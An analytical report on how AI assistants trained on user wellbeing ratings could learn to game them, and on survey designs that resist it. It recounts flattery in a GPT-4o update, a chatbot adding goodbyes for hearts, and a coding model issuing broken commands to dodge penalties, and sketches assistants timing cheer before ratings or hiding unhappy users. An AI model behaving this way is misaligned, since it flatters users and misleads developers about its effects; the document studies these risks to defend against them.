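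Still, the goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 7% of the increase. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A more cheerful tone is much harder to identify as a trick than repeated goodbyes are, because the answer depends on whether users are better off, which hearts don't measure.

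A heart rates a single reply rather than the user's life as a whole, but training on hearts still changed how the chatbot ended conversations, which is where a developer would probably put a wellbeing question. The study also shows that scarce feedback is not much of an obstacle. Once a model can predict the rating, it can score every reply in training, including replies no user has seen.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

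On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the assistant's memory of a user seemed to make the flattery worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and because it made several changes at once, outsiders can't tell how much the rating-based reward contributed.

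Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy yet, and it released the new version because users had responded well.

Users in that trial preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The flattering version therefore also did better on a measure that took days to collect, so the immediacy of a thumbs-up was only part of the problem.

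In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. A longer view would help policy A in the café example. But long-term satisfaction is still a rating, and an assistant that flatters someone every day may raise it too.

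### Avoiding a bad score

A model can also raise its average reward by making sure its failures don't count. At one point, Cursor discarded any training example in which its coding model issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the rewards.

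An assistant could also raise the average rating by changing which users give one. Suppose the rating box appears only when a user says goodbye. An assistant that leads unhappy users to close the app without a goodbye would then raise the average. This would have the same effect as showing rating prompts only to satisfied customers, except that no one would have chosen to do it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than simulated tests to expose such tricks, because people trying to get something done will complain. This is convincing for programming, where a missing edit is obvious, but less so for wellbeing ratings. Someone who answers 8 instead of 7 after a warm goodbye has no reason to complain, and probably doesn't know that the goodbye affected the rating.

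### What would make rating gaming more or less likely?

No published study appears to show a model learning to choose when to ask a life-satisfaction question, or to influence the user before asking it. The experiments rewarded models for thumbs, hearts and reactions to computer code. There is good evidence that models learn in training to do whatever raises a rating, and fair evidence that a good mood slightly raises life-satisfaction ratings, but nobody seems to have tested the two effects together.

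Memory across chats would make ratings easier to game. An assistant that remembers the day the café opened can bring it up whenever a rating is due. But training would favour preparing a user over several chats only if it gave the earlier chats some credit for the later rating, rather than rewarding each chat only for the rating at its own end.

An assistant that cannot see the survey schedule could still learn to end every chat warmly. Suppose a rating follows one chat in fifty. The habit would have drawbacks in all fifty, perhaps less helpful answers, and anyone who read a few of the chats could notice the pattern. If the assistant could see when a rating was coming, it could raise the rating just as much by saving the happy memory for that one chat. A reviewer reading chats at random would then need to read about fifty to find an example. Standard tests missed the models that targeted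 2% of users for much the same reason.

An assistant that chooses when to message users could also raise ratings through timing. It could learn to send check-ins on Saturday mornings, or just after a user mentions good news. By the earlier estimate, even rather poor guesses about which of ten occasions is best would add about 0.2 points, twice what policy B gains from the happy memory.

An assistant is less likely to learn to game ratings when they are sparse and noisy, but this mainly protects small products. In the café example, the choice of policy explains only about 0.2% of the variance in the immediate ratings, so with a few hundred ratings a month, training would favour one policy over another by chance. But noise hides the effect of good advice at least as well as it hides a mood effect, so ratings noisy enough to prevent gaming would also be too noisy to teach the assistant anything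 useful. Jackson and colleagues found that their signal was noisy and needed large batches of data, which a popular assistant can easily supply.

Other training objectives can limit the effect of training on a rating if they carry enough weight. Meta's researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes when they gave hearts a weight of 0.1, but "bye" still appeared nearly three times as often as before. OpenAI's experience shows that adding a new signal can also weaken an objective that had been working.

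A more precise remedy is to penalise the unwanted behaviour directly. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops unjustified agreement from increasing, while keeping the model's other behaviour as close as possible to what training would otherwise have produced. The same approach could work for warm endings, but the developer would need to anticipate the behaviour and be able to detect it. The penalty would also discourage the assistant from mentioning a happy memory to someone who would be glad of it.

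## Are reports of momentary feeling harder to manipulate than judgements of life?

A developer worried about mood effects could ask users how they feel at the moment instead of asking them to judge their lives. Reporting a feeling takes less memory and judgement, which leaves an assistant fewer ways to influence the answer. But any change in a user's mood also changes the report, so the results depend heavily on which moments the developer samples.

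### Three ways to measure feelings

In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random moments and they immediately report how happy or stressed they are. Researchers average the reports. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) analysed four such studies, in which 1,889 people received four or five prompts a day for four weeks.

Kahneman and four colleagues published a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method, in 2004. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast, and rate their feelings during each one. Researchers usually weight each rating by the length of the episode. Suppose a woman rates a one-hour commute 3 out of 10 for happiness, eight hours of work 5, and the remaining seven hours 7. Her average for the day is (1×3 + 8×5 + 7×7)/16, or 5.75. If she spent 20 minutes of those seven hours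 with an assistant and rated them 10 instead of 7, her average would rise by only 0.06.

The quickest method is a single question such as "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?" It suits large surveys because an interviewer can phone at any time of day.

The National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013), a chapter of a report on official statistics, describes a study that compared three ways of measuring mood and symptoms. For four days, 120 older adults, most with knee arthritis, reported how they felt six times a day. They also reconstructed one of those days and, at the end, gave a summary of all four. Average happiness was 2.8 in the repeated reports, 2.7 in the reconstructions and 3.0 in the summaries. For pain, the averages were 1.2, 1.1 and 1.5. The reconstructions covered only one day, but their averages were closer to those of the repeated reports than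 the summaries' averages were.

### Kahneman's case for asking about the moment

Kahneman et al. (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, argue that judging a past experience requires remembering it and evaluating it, and that both processes are fallible. In one experiment, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. People were more willing to repeat the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

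If people add up their own experiences this badly, researchers can ask about feelings one at a time and combine the answers themselves. According to Lucas, Kahneman later argued that such reports come closer to measuring objective happiness than judgements made afterwards. They should also be harder to manipulate in one respect, because the researcher decides how much weight each hour of the day gets. An assistant can't change that weighting, even if it could lead a user to give a promotion too much weight when judging their life.

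### Twenty minutes out of sixteen hours

The National Academies' *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues*, another chapter of the 2013 report, gives the example of good news about a favourite team, which can improve someone's mood for an afternoon without improving their life as a whole. Any effect of that mood on a life rating is an error, but an accurate report of how the person felt that afternoon would include it.

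An assistant can raise a rating more easily when the question is about the present moment. According to the larger mood experiments, raising mood by 1 SD raises a life-satisfaction rating by about 0.15 SD. The same change raises an accurate report of current mood by 1 SD, nearly seven times as much.

Timing can reverse this advantage. A 20-minute chat takes up about 2% of a 16-hour waking day, but if the developer asks for ratings only after chats, all the ratings come from those few minutes. Suppose a chat raises a user's mood by 0.5 SD, as the warm ending did in the café example, and the effect disappears when the next activity begins. The table shows the average rise in each kind of rating, assuming a random prompt can reach the user during the chat.

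| Question | Asked while the lift lasts | Asked at a random waking moment |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel right now? | 0.50 SD | 0.010 SD |
| How satisfied are you with your life? | 0.075 SD | 0.002 SD |

Asking at a random moment instead of after a chat cuts the chat's effect on the rating by a factor of 48, whichever question the developer uses. The choice of question matters less. The question about feelings is the easiest of the four to manipulate when it is asked after a chat, but at random moments it accurately measures how much better the user's day was, which is 0.010 SD. If the pleasant mood lasted two more hours, the day would be better by about 0.07 SD, and ratings taken at random moments would reflect that too.

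Asking users how they feel at random times could also detect harm that ratings after chats miss. For example, a user who talked to the assistant instead of a friend might feel lonely later that evening.

This accuracy requires a lot of data. A developer would need about 60 ratings per policy to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD straight after a chat, but roughly 150,000 to detect the corresponding difference of 0.010 SD across the day. A benefit that small should be hard to detect, but small lasting benefits would be just as hard to detect.

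Experience sampling also has a weakness, because people do not skip prompts at random. The National Research Council points out that a parent may ignore the phone during a child's first steps, and a couple may ignore it during a fight. In the two samples where Scharbert and colleagues sent four prompts a day, participants averaged 66 and 49 usable answers out of a possible 112. If an assistant's users put off answering until they felt better, the assistant would seem to have made them happier.

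### Do earlier questions affect reports of feeling?

Gallup's political questions hardly changed people's reports of yesterday's emotions. This may be because reports of feeling resist context effects, or because the emotion questions came later in the interview, as the National Academies note, and so were further from the political questions.

Other experiments show that context can affect reports of feeling too. The UK's Office for National Statistics randomly varied whether positive or negative emotions came first in a list. People who saw the positive ones first reported feeling more relaxed, calm, excited and energised, but also more worried and bored, than people who saw the negative ones first. Putting positive emotions first would therefore raise a score based only on positive feelings, but the two effects would partly cancel in a score that subtracts negative feelings from positive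 ones.

A nearby question can also change what people think they are rating. In *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014) gave nearly 4,000 Americans several measures of wellbeing. One question about happiness yesterday came soon after a question about life satisfaction. A factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together, placed the answers to that question with the life judgements rather than with other questions about yesterday. Some respondents had probably rated their lives again instead of the previous day.

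The choice of emotions to ask about also matters. The National Academies report that older people and East Asians tend to value calm more, and excitement less, than younger people and Americans of European descent. If a developer asked only about excitement and joy, training could favour an assistant that made people excited, even those who would rather be calm.

### The weight of peaks and endings

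Asking users once about yesterday interrupts them less than prompting them throughout the day, but their answers depend on memory. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. In the classic cold-water experiment, most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials, which ended with milder pain.

A user's happiness might be 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10 over the four quarters of one day, and 4, 6, 6 and 8 over those of another. Both days average 6 and peak at 8. If the user rated each day by averaging only its peak and its end, the first would get a 6 and the second an 8. An assistant could therefore raise the rating without raising average happiness by saving its most cheerful conversation for bedtime.

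*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled many studies and found that the peak-end effect was large, and stronger than the effect of how long the experience lasted. But people whose last hour was good often had a good day overall, so their rating may match the ending without depending on it. Researchers have to control for the average feeling over the whole experience before they can say that people give endings too much weight.

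Scharbert and colleagues did this and found that peaks and endings still had a disproportionate influence on how happy people later said they were. The effect varied with the wording of the question. Whole weeks mattered more than single moments, so one charming conversation would probably have little effect on a monthly survey, but a week of them just before the survey could have more.

Evidence is mixed on whether the end of a day sways how people rate the whole day. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study that used day reconstruction in three national samples. The time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated the day, and endings hardly mattered. But the National Research Council cites patients whose ratings of a day's pain leaned towards their last report of the day. Strength of feeling may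 explain the difference, since the well-known demonstrations of ending effects used ice-cold water and invasive medical procedures. Most conversations with an assistant involve much milder feelings, but a user in crisis late at night is closer to the patients in pain.

Day reconstruction reduces the problem because people have to go back through the whole day before they rate any of it. But their present mood and any help they are given can still affect the result. If the assistant ran the exercise, it could spend more time on a pleasant lunch than on the argument that followed, so a plain form would be safer than a friendly interviewer.

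### Are life judgements less reliable?

*Comparing the Reliability and Validity of Global Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Hudson, Anusic and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies comparing global questions, which ask people to sum up their wellbeing, with a short form of day reconstruction, which builds up a report from actual episodes. The global answers were more stable over a month and agreed as well or better with ratings from people who knew the participants. If life judgements were mostly passing mood, the day reconstructions should have been more stable and agreed better with those ratings.

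The stability result counts less against day reconstruction than it seems to, because someone who had a bad Tuesday in March and a pleasant one in April should give different answers. The National Research Council cites a study in which 30% to 50% of the variation in daily feelings was from day to day, most of it apparently real. Agreement with other people's ratings is stronger evidence for global questions, because a participant's passing mood would not affect what a friend wrote.

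Asking on more days makes reports of feeling steadier. If answers from two separate days correlate at r, then the average of n days should correlate with the average of another n days at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kapteyn and colleagues surveyed people twice, about four weeks apart. The question about happiness yesterday had a retest correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.79 for the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three days of answers would raise the happiness question's correlation to 0.80. That may be optimistic, because some people seem to have answered this question as a life judgement. With other wordings, the correlation for happiness ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Reaching 0.80 would take four days of answers at 0.50 and about seven at 0.36.

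The two kinds of measure also produce different average scores. *Global reports of well-being overestimate aggregated daily states of well-being* found that people's overall evaluations of a two-week period were higher than the average of their daily reports on every measure, including life satisfaction. If the gap is the same for all users, it doesn't favour any version of an assistant. But a developer who switched from daily questions to a fortnightly one could mistake the resulting rise in scores for progress.

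### Would several questions be safer than one?

Scores on the full Satisfaction With Life Scale are more stable on retest than answers to any of its five statements, which had retest correlations of 0.65 to 0.73 in Kapteyn and colleagues' survey. But a good mood can still raise all five answers at once.

Averaging the answers may even help an assistant learn to exploit mood. By the earlier estimate, random error makes up 28% of the variance in answers to a single life-satisfaction question. Averaging five equally good questions would cut the error variance to a fifth and the total variance by about 22%. A developer could then detect a real improvement in people's lives with about a fifth fewer users, but so could training pick up a mood effect of the same size.

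Questions are more useful as a check when they measure different things. Kapteyn and colleagues found that positive and negative feelings formed separate groups, so a person can report plenty of both. If users say they are more cheerful but no less worried or lonely, their assistant may be good company without having solved any of their problems. The Flourish trial similarly found an increase in positive feelings but no detectable change in negative ones. That was still a benefit, but a developer who combined the answers into one score could not have told which feelings had changed.

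Adding unlike questions can weaken a life-satisfaction scale. Lucas notes that the items in these scales tend to mean nearly the same thing, and that those which stray from the main idea often work less well. Some topics may also suit daily questions better than others. In *Capturing daily well-being*, Ploke, Batinic and Stieger (2026) adapted a broad wellbeing questionnaire for daily use with 262 people. The evidence for the daily version was strongest for the total score and the section on emotions.

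### Questions about sleep, conflict and goals

Mood should matter less for a specific question, such as how many hours someone slept last night, than for a question about life as a whole. Answers to specific questions can also reflect real help sooner. The National Academies say that, to find out whether a new traffic scheme works, it is better to ask people about traffic than about their wellbeing. Similarly, an assistant that helps someone sleep may change their answer about sleep within days, long before it changes their life rating.

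The wording of the question still matters, because a person's rating can change when their standard of comparison changes. The National Academies repeat a hypothetical case in which a woman rates her chronic pain 7 out of 10. She then has kidney stones, which hurt far more, and afterwards rates the same chronic pain 5. An assistant that told users about other people's terrible nights might improve their ratings of sleep quality in the same way, but it would have more trouble changing the number of hours they reported sleeping.

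With specific questions, the greater danger is that an assistant will improve the answers by narrowing the person's life. A user who stops seeing a difficult brother will report fewer arguments, and one who replaces the goal "finish my degree" with "read a chapter a week" will report better progress. Both reports would be honest, so correcting for mood would not help. A developer could record the original goal and keep asking about progress towards it, but that would penalise an assistant for helping people change their goals, which they sometimes have good reason to do.

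### What good feeling leaves out

Even a perfect record of feelings would omit things that people care about. Loewenstein and Ubel, whom the National Academies quote, found only small differences in mood between dialysis patients and healthy people over a week of repeated reports. Yet people with serious conditions often say they would make great sacrifices to be cured. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that judging policy by feelings alone risks "treating an increase in cases of paraplegia as a welfare-neutral event". An assistant rewarded only for good feelings would have little reason to encourage a patient who had got used to an illness to pursue a tiring treatment. It might also steer people away from revising for exams or visiting a dying parent.

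This is a strong objection to using feelings as the only reward, but a weaker argument for using life judgements instead, because people also adapt their life judgements to their circumstances and may be satisfied for lack of anything better. In a survey of employees of a Minnesota health company, reported in *Concordance Between Life Satisfaction and Six Elements of Well-Being*, two-thirds of those who rated their life satisfaction 9 or 10 met fewer than five of the researchers' six criteria for wellbeing. They may have accepted poor circumstances, or their satisfaction may have come from something not on the list.

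Life satisfaction seems to cover more than pleasant feelings. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, compared the two most common life questions, life satisfaction and Cantril's ladder, in a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, life satisfaction was more closely related than the ladder to a set of eleven other questions about happiness, health, purpose, character, relationships and financial security. Its average correlation was 0.71 with happiness, 0.52 with meaning and 0.46 with relationships. But each person answered all the questions in one survey, so if mood affects life satisfaction more than it affects the ladder, mood could explain part of the difference.

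Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) argues that life satisfaction and feelings come from different philosophical traditions and need separate measures. Separate measures would also help developers notice when an assistant raises one while lowering the other, which a single combined reward would hide.

The table compares the main options. Its answering times come from Kapteyn and colleagues and the National Research Council, and the speeds of response are rough judgements.

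| Measure | What can move it falsely | Response to real improvement | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, one question | Mood, recent topics, comparison standards | Weeks to months | About 12 seconds |
| Satisfaction With Life Scale, five items | The same, with less random error | Weeks to months | 70 to 80 seconds |
| Feeling right now, asked after a chat | The chat, if its brief effect stands for the whole day | Immediate, but misses most of the day | About 8 to 17 seconds per emotion |
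| Feeling right now, asked at random moments | Skipped prompts | Immediate, in proportion to the time affected | Several interruptions a day |
| Yesterday's feelings, asked directly | Present mood, peaks and endings, nearby questions | One day | About 2 minutes for 15 emotions |
| Day reconstruction | Present mood, help with choosing or recalling episodes | One day | Up to an hour for the full version |
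| Sleep, conflict or progress on a named goal | Shifted standards, easier goals, avoiding people | Days to weeks | Probably seconds per question |

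## When, how and by whom should users be asked?

Besides choosing a question, a developer must decide when to send it, who should appear to be asking, and which users should get it. Survey researchers have tested ways to protect answers from mood and context, but on respondents whom nobody was trying to cheer up. Each method blocks only some ways of raising a rating, so a developer would need several at once.

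### Waiting for the mood to fade

The simplest defence is to wait. Suppose a chat adds 0.10 points to a life-satisfaction rating through mood, as the warm ending did in the café example, and the effect halves every three hours. After t hours, what remains is

0.10 × 2^(−t/3)

If the effect halves every three hours, only 0.0004 points of it remain after 24 hours. The three-hour figure is an assumption, because none of the chatbot trials tracked mood from hour to hour. The table also shows a slower case, in which the effect halves every 12 hours.

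| When the rating arrives | Left if the effect halves every 3 hours | Left if it halves every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| At a random time in the next 16 hours | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| 24 hours later | 0.0004 | 0.025 |
| A week later | 0 | Less than 0.00001 |

A day may be too short if moods last longer than expected, but a week is enough in both cases.

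Waiting before asking does less to remove the effects of changed beliefs. If an assistant has convinced a user that her marriage is happier than she thought, she may still believe it a week later, whether or not it is true. How long a topic stays on someone's mind after a conversation is also unknown. Gallup's political questions still affected answers given about 16 questions later, but that was within a single phone call.

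The wait must also be long enough for good advice to work. A survey after 24 hours would miss most of the benefit of a better job or a repaired friendship, so a delay of two to six weeks makes more sense, though fewer people reply.

### Random timing and the constant companion

If the survey always arrived 24 hours after a chat, an assistant that sent a friendly message an hour before the survey would score better, and training could reinforce this behavior. Random timing prevents this, and it also prevents an assistant from asking only on a user's good days.

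It does not remove the mood effect altogether. If the survey arrives at a random time in the 16 hours after a chat, the average effect is

(0.10 / 16) × (3 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−16/3)) ≈ 0.026 points

About a quarter of the original effect remains because some surveys still arrive within an hour or two of the chat. Sending the survey at a random moment over four weeks instead would reduce the average effect of that one chat to 0.0006 points.

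This works less well for someone who talks to an assistant all day. Suppose a user chats once every four waking hours, and each chat brings the effect back to 0.10 points, however much is left from the last one. Between chats, the effect averages 0.065 points and never falls below about 0.04. This user will be in a better mood than usual at almost any random moment in the day. A 24-hour delay does not help either, because the user will have had several more chats by then.

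This biases answers to a question about life as a whole, and random timing cannot correct it. A developer could survey only users who happen to have gone a day without the assistant, but that would leave out the people who use it most. It could instead ask a random group of willing users to stop using the assistant for two days before answering. In the trial that paid people to give up AI assistants, two weeks without them had no clear effect on emotional state, so a two-day break might not distort the answers much. But most of those people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and someone attached to an AI companion could miss it badly.

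National statistics offices spread out their interviews for similar reasons. The OECD recommends interviewing on every day of the week and, ideally, throughout the year, including holidays. If that is impossible, it recommends interviewing during the same period each year.

Experience sampling spreads the questions over even more occasions and asks about a short period each time. One item in *Development and validation of single-item experience sampling measures of wellbeing in teens* reads "How connected to others did you feel in the past 10 min?" Depending on the item, lasting differences between the teenagers accounted for only 21% to 38% of the variation in answers. The rest came from changes between moments and from random error, so a developer using such items would need many answers from each person to learn much about that person.

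### A separate sender and a hidden schedule

Out-of-band elicitation means collecting a rating through a channel that the assistant neither controls nor sees. For example, a research team could text users a link to a short form. The assistant then cannot word the request, add a compliment just above the rating box or remark on the answer. Users may also feel less need to be polite, and are less likely to treat the question as a continuation of the conversation.

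The channel can affect the ratings. The National Academies describe an analysis of a large British survey in which people rated their life satisfaction about 0.5 points higher by phone than face to face. That difference is ten times the 0.05-point gap between the two policies in the earlier example. According to the OECD, people also tend to give lower ratings online than to an interviewer, although the difference may be small. A developer that moved its question from the chat to an emailed form could see ratings fall even if its users' lives had not changed. It should use the same channel for every version of the assistant and should not compare ratings from different channels.

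The people running the survey need some independence too. A product team whose bonuses depend on the ratings has an incentive to try different sending times and keep the one that produces the highest ratings. American hospitals use approved outside companies for their patient surveys, and a developer could do the same or hire a university.

The developer needs to draw survey dates at random and store them where the assistant cannot read them, even when surveys are sent through a separate channel. If every user gets a survey on day 14, training could reward whatever the assistant does on day 13, even if nobody has told it about the survey. An assistant with no sign of when a rating is due could raise ratings only by being cheerful in every chat, which reviewers are more likely to notice.

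The assistant can learn the survey schedule from users or their email. A user may mention the survey, and an assistant with memory may keep a note of it. An assistant with access to the user's email may see the invitation before the user does. A developer would have to hide invitations from the assistant and discard ratings from users who discussed the survey with it before answering. If some versions of the assistant prompted more of these discussions than others, discarding the ratings would distort the comparison, so the developer should report how many ratings it removed from each version.

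### The questions just before the rating

The OECD recommends placing wellbeing questions straight after neutral ones about age, gender or household composition, with a short introduction to separate them from what came before. General questions should come before specific ones. The life-satisfaction question in its core module is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" "These days" is meant to make people consider and judge their life rather than report their current mood.

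Another option is a buffer question, which redirects people's attention before they give the rating. According to the World Happiness Report (2013), Gallup's question about personal life removed over 80% of the effect of its political questions. The original figures, in Deaton's book chapter *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of America*, imply a reduction of at least 83%. Gallup gave the buffer to everyone who had heard political questions, so its effect was estimated by comparing results before and after it was added. But the gap between the two halves of the sample shrank as soon as Gallup added the buffer, which makes coincidence unlikely.

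The last of the gap disappeared four months later, when Gallup dropped one of its two remaining political questions. The dropped question asked whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the United States. The buffer had reduced the gap, and removing an upsetting question seems to have eliminated the rest, but a developer cannot remove the subject of a user's conversation.

Buffers may be unreliable. The only remedy that worked online for Stone and colleagues did not work again in their national sample. A buffer can also create a new context effect, for instance by making people think about their family just before they rate their whole life. Gallup's buffer was a question about satisfaction, so some people may have chosen a step on the ladder to match the answer they had just given. Neutral factual questions avoid this problem, but they may do less to change the subject.

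No buffer is likely to undo a good mood, and the experiments all dealt with a question or two rather than twenty minutes of conversation. An assistant that delivered the buffer could also use it to raise the rating further. A neutral opening is easy to add to a delay, but it is therefore a poor replacement for one.

### Comparing versions of the assistant

A developer can learn little about an assistant from an average rating of 7.4, because its users may have been happy before they started using it or may have answered in a sunny week. The developer can remove most of these influences by randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant and comparing their average ratings. The season, the survey channel and the users' earlier lives then affect both averages alike.

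Random assignment shows that the assistant version caused the difference in ratings, but not that it improved anyone's life, because the difference still includes the effects of mood and context. The comparison must therefore also use delayed ratings.

It also takes a lot of answers. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where d is the true difference the developer wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. With d = 0.10 points and an SD of 2, n is about 6,280. If one person in five replies, the developer must send about 31,400 invitations per version, or 62,800 for both.

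| True difference | Answers per version | Invitations per version at a 20% reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 points | 1,570 | 7,850 |
| 0.10 points | 6,280 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 points | 25,100 | 126,000 |

An SD of 2 is a cautious choice. With the SD of 1.5 used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.10 points would take about 3,500 answers per version. The OECD advises using at least 2,000 respondents in national surveys, and ideally 5,000 or more. With an SD of 2, a developer could reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 points with 2,000 answers per version, or about 0.11 points with 5,000.

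Asking everyone for a rating before assigning them to a version would reduce the number of answers needed afterwards. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.6, which is typical for a single question, adjusting for the first removes 36% of the variance in the second. The number of answers needed then falls from 6,280 to about 4,020.

Users would also have to stay on one version for weeks, which is awkward for a company that constantly updates its product. The result is one comparison between two versions, with no scores for individual replies, so the method is slow for training but well suited to deciding which version to release. A company that repeatedly released the higher-rated version would still be selecting for ratings, but an algorithm that learns from every chat would have far more chances to find ways to raise ratings without making users more satisfied with their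 lives.

### Who answers

Choosing users at random prevents an app from surveying only satisfied ones, but the assistant can still affect who replies. Users who feel grateful to it may be more willing to answer a survey about their lives, and disappointed users may have deleted the app.

Suppose that half of the users would rate their lives 8 and half would rate them 6. With one version of the assistant, 20% of both groups reply and the average is 7.0. With the other, 22% of the happier group and 18% of the unhappier group reply, and the average is

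(0.22 × 8 + 0.18 × 6) / 0.40 = 7.1

The second version appears to be 0.10 points better, although no one's life has changed. The 62,800 invitations were meant to detect a difference of this size, and sending more would only make the false result look more certain. Checking the overall reply rate would not expose the error, because it is 20% for both versions.

The developer can detect this problem by using ratings collected before assignment to check whether people who began with low ratings are less likely to reply under one version than under the other. In the example, about 15,700 invitations per version go to this unhappier group, and roughly 6,000 per version would be enough to detect a fall in its reply rate from 20% to 18%. The developer could then give each answer from that group more weight to make up for the missing replies.

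Researchers who use experience sampling make similar checks. *Uncovering the Missing Pieces*, a study of young people and media use, examined whether missing a prompt was related to people's answers to the previous one, including how they had felt during the last hour and whether they were alone. Such checks can miss recent changes. A user who rated her life 8 in March and lost her job in April still counts as one of the happier users when she stops replying in May.

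A higher reply rate reduces this bias. If 82% of the happier group and 78% of the unhappier group replied, the same gap of four percentage points would raise the average by only 0.025. Collecting 6,280 answers at an 80% reply rate would also take only 7,850 invitations. So a developer might do better to pay a smaller group to answer than to survey a larger one without pay. If it cannot pay everyone, it can offer a random sample of nonrespondents enough money to answer. Their ratings would show how far the other nonrespondents might differ from the people who replied at first, provided that most of the sample accepted.

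The National Academies say that new methods are needed to study the wellbeing of people who refuse surveys, and raise the possibility that happier people are more willing to take part. If so, an ordinary survey would overstate the population's average wellbeing. Much of that error would cancel out when comparing versions of an assistant, but not any part that an assistant caused by affecting who takes part.

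### Longer studies of people using AI

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, Cornell and Stanford, explain how to study people's use of AI over longer periods. They want language researchers to measure how people change over months of use, as well as the quality of single replies. One of their examples is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation might reflect curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks may be a sign of serious trouble. The number of messages is similar in both cases, so a developer needs to record the time between them.

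Mitchell and colleagues compare randomised trials with records of everyday use as sources of such evidence. Trials can isolate the effect of one feature, such as flattery, but people drop out, behave differently because they know researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks (several of the cited trials lasted between three and twelve). Records of everyday use avoid the artificial setting but cannot show what caused a change, and private companies hold most of them.

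A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by randomly assigning users to different versions of its assistant during normal use, which outside researchers can rarely do. The best evidence on whether an assistant improves lives may therefore have to come from the company that sells it, which is a good reason for the company to publish its study plan before collecting the data.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest estimating people's psychological state from what they write to a chatbot. This would avoid missing replies, since users would not have to answer a question. But they warn that such estimates are weak and depend on the setting, and that someone who never mentions a problem may still have it. Using the estimates in training is also risky because users' tone in the journaling study moved towards the chatbot's within a few messages. An assistant scored on its users' wording could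 therefore raise its score by writing more cheerfully. A rating that arrives by text message two weeks later is much harder to influence in this way.

They want developers to use long-term measures as limits on training or as rewards. Their paper proposes a plan but reports no experiment, so it offers no evidence of how an assistant would respond. Anderson and colleagues are more cautious and ask for validation first. Even a measure that tracks wellbeing well today has not been validated for an assistant trained to raise it, so limits seem the safer way to start. For example, a developer could refuse to release any version whose users report lower wellbeing after a month. A limit encourages less gaming than a reward does, because raising the rating above the required level brings no further benefit.

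### Consent, privacy and fatigue

Hiding the purpose of the ratings from users would be dishonest, but knowing it can make them more generous, as it did with employers rating freelancers. The better compromise is to explain the purpose fully when people join and leave it out of the individual requests. The developer can hide the survey's timing from the assistant without misleading users, who have agreed to a survey at some point in the coming weeks.

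For studies that last months, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change what they share during the study. Consent given at the start is a poor guide to what someone wants after a divorce or a diagnosis. But people who withdraw after a bad experience also drop out of the data, so a developer should count withdrawals for each version, just as it counts missing replies.

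Comparing versions requires less personal information than scoring individual chats. The developer has to know which version a person used and how they rated their life before and after using it, but does not need to read their conversations. Training on individual ratings would require linking each rating to the chats that preceded it, which may include a user's account of an affair or an illness.

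Mitchell and colleagues mention local differential privacy, in which each person's device adds noise to the data before sending it. Suppose each phone has a 50% chance of replacing its user's answer with a random number from 0 to 10. No one who sees a 3 can be sure that the user is unhappy. However, the measured difference between versions shrinks by half and the answers become more spread out. If the original answers have an average of 7 and an SD of 2, detecting a true difference of 0.10 points would take about 50,000 answers per version, eight times as many as without the noise. A large company could collect that many answers, but a small one could not run the study.

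Too many surveys also wear people out. The OECD keeps its question sets short partly to avoid fatigue, and its core module takes about a minute. In a daily diary study, Ploke and colleagues found that offering fewer answer options helped people to keep responding. The burden on each person can be tiny if an assistant has ten million users, because the 62,800 invitations needed for one comparison are a small share of that number. A product with 100,000 users and a limit of four requests per user per year could run only about six such comparisons annually.

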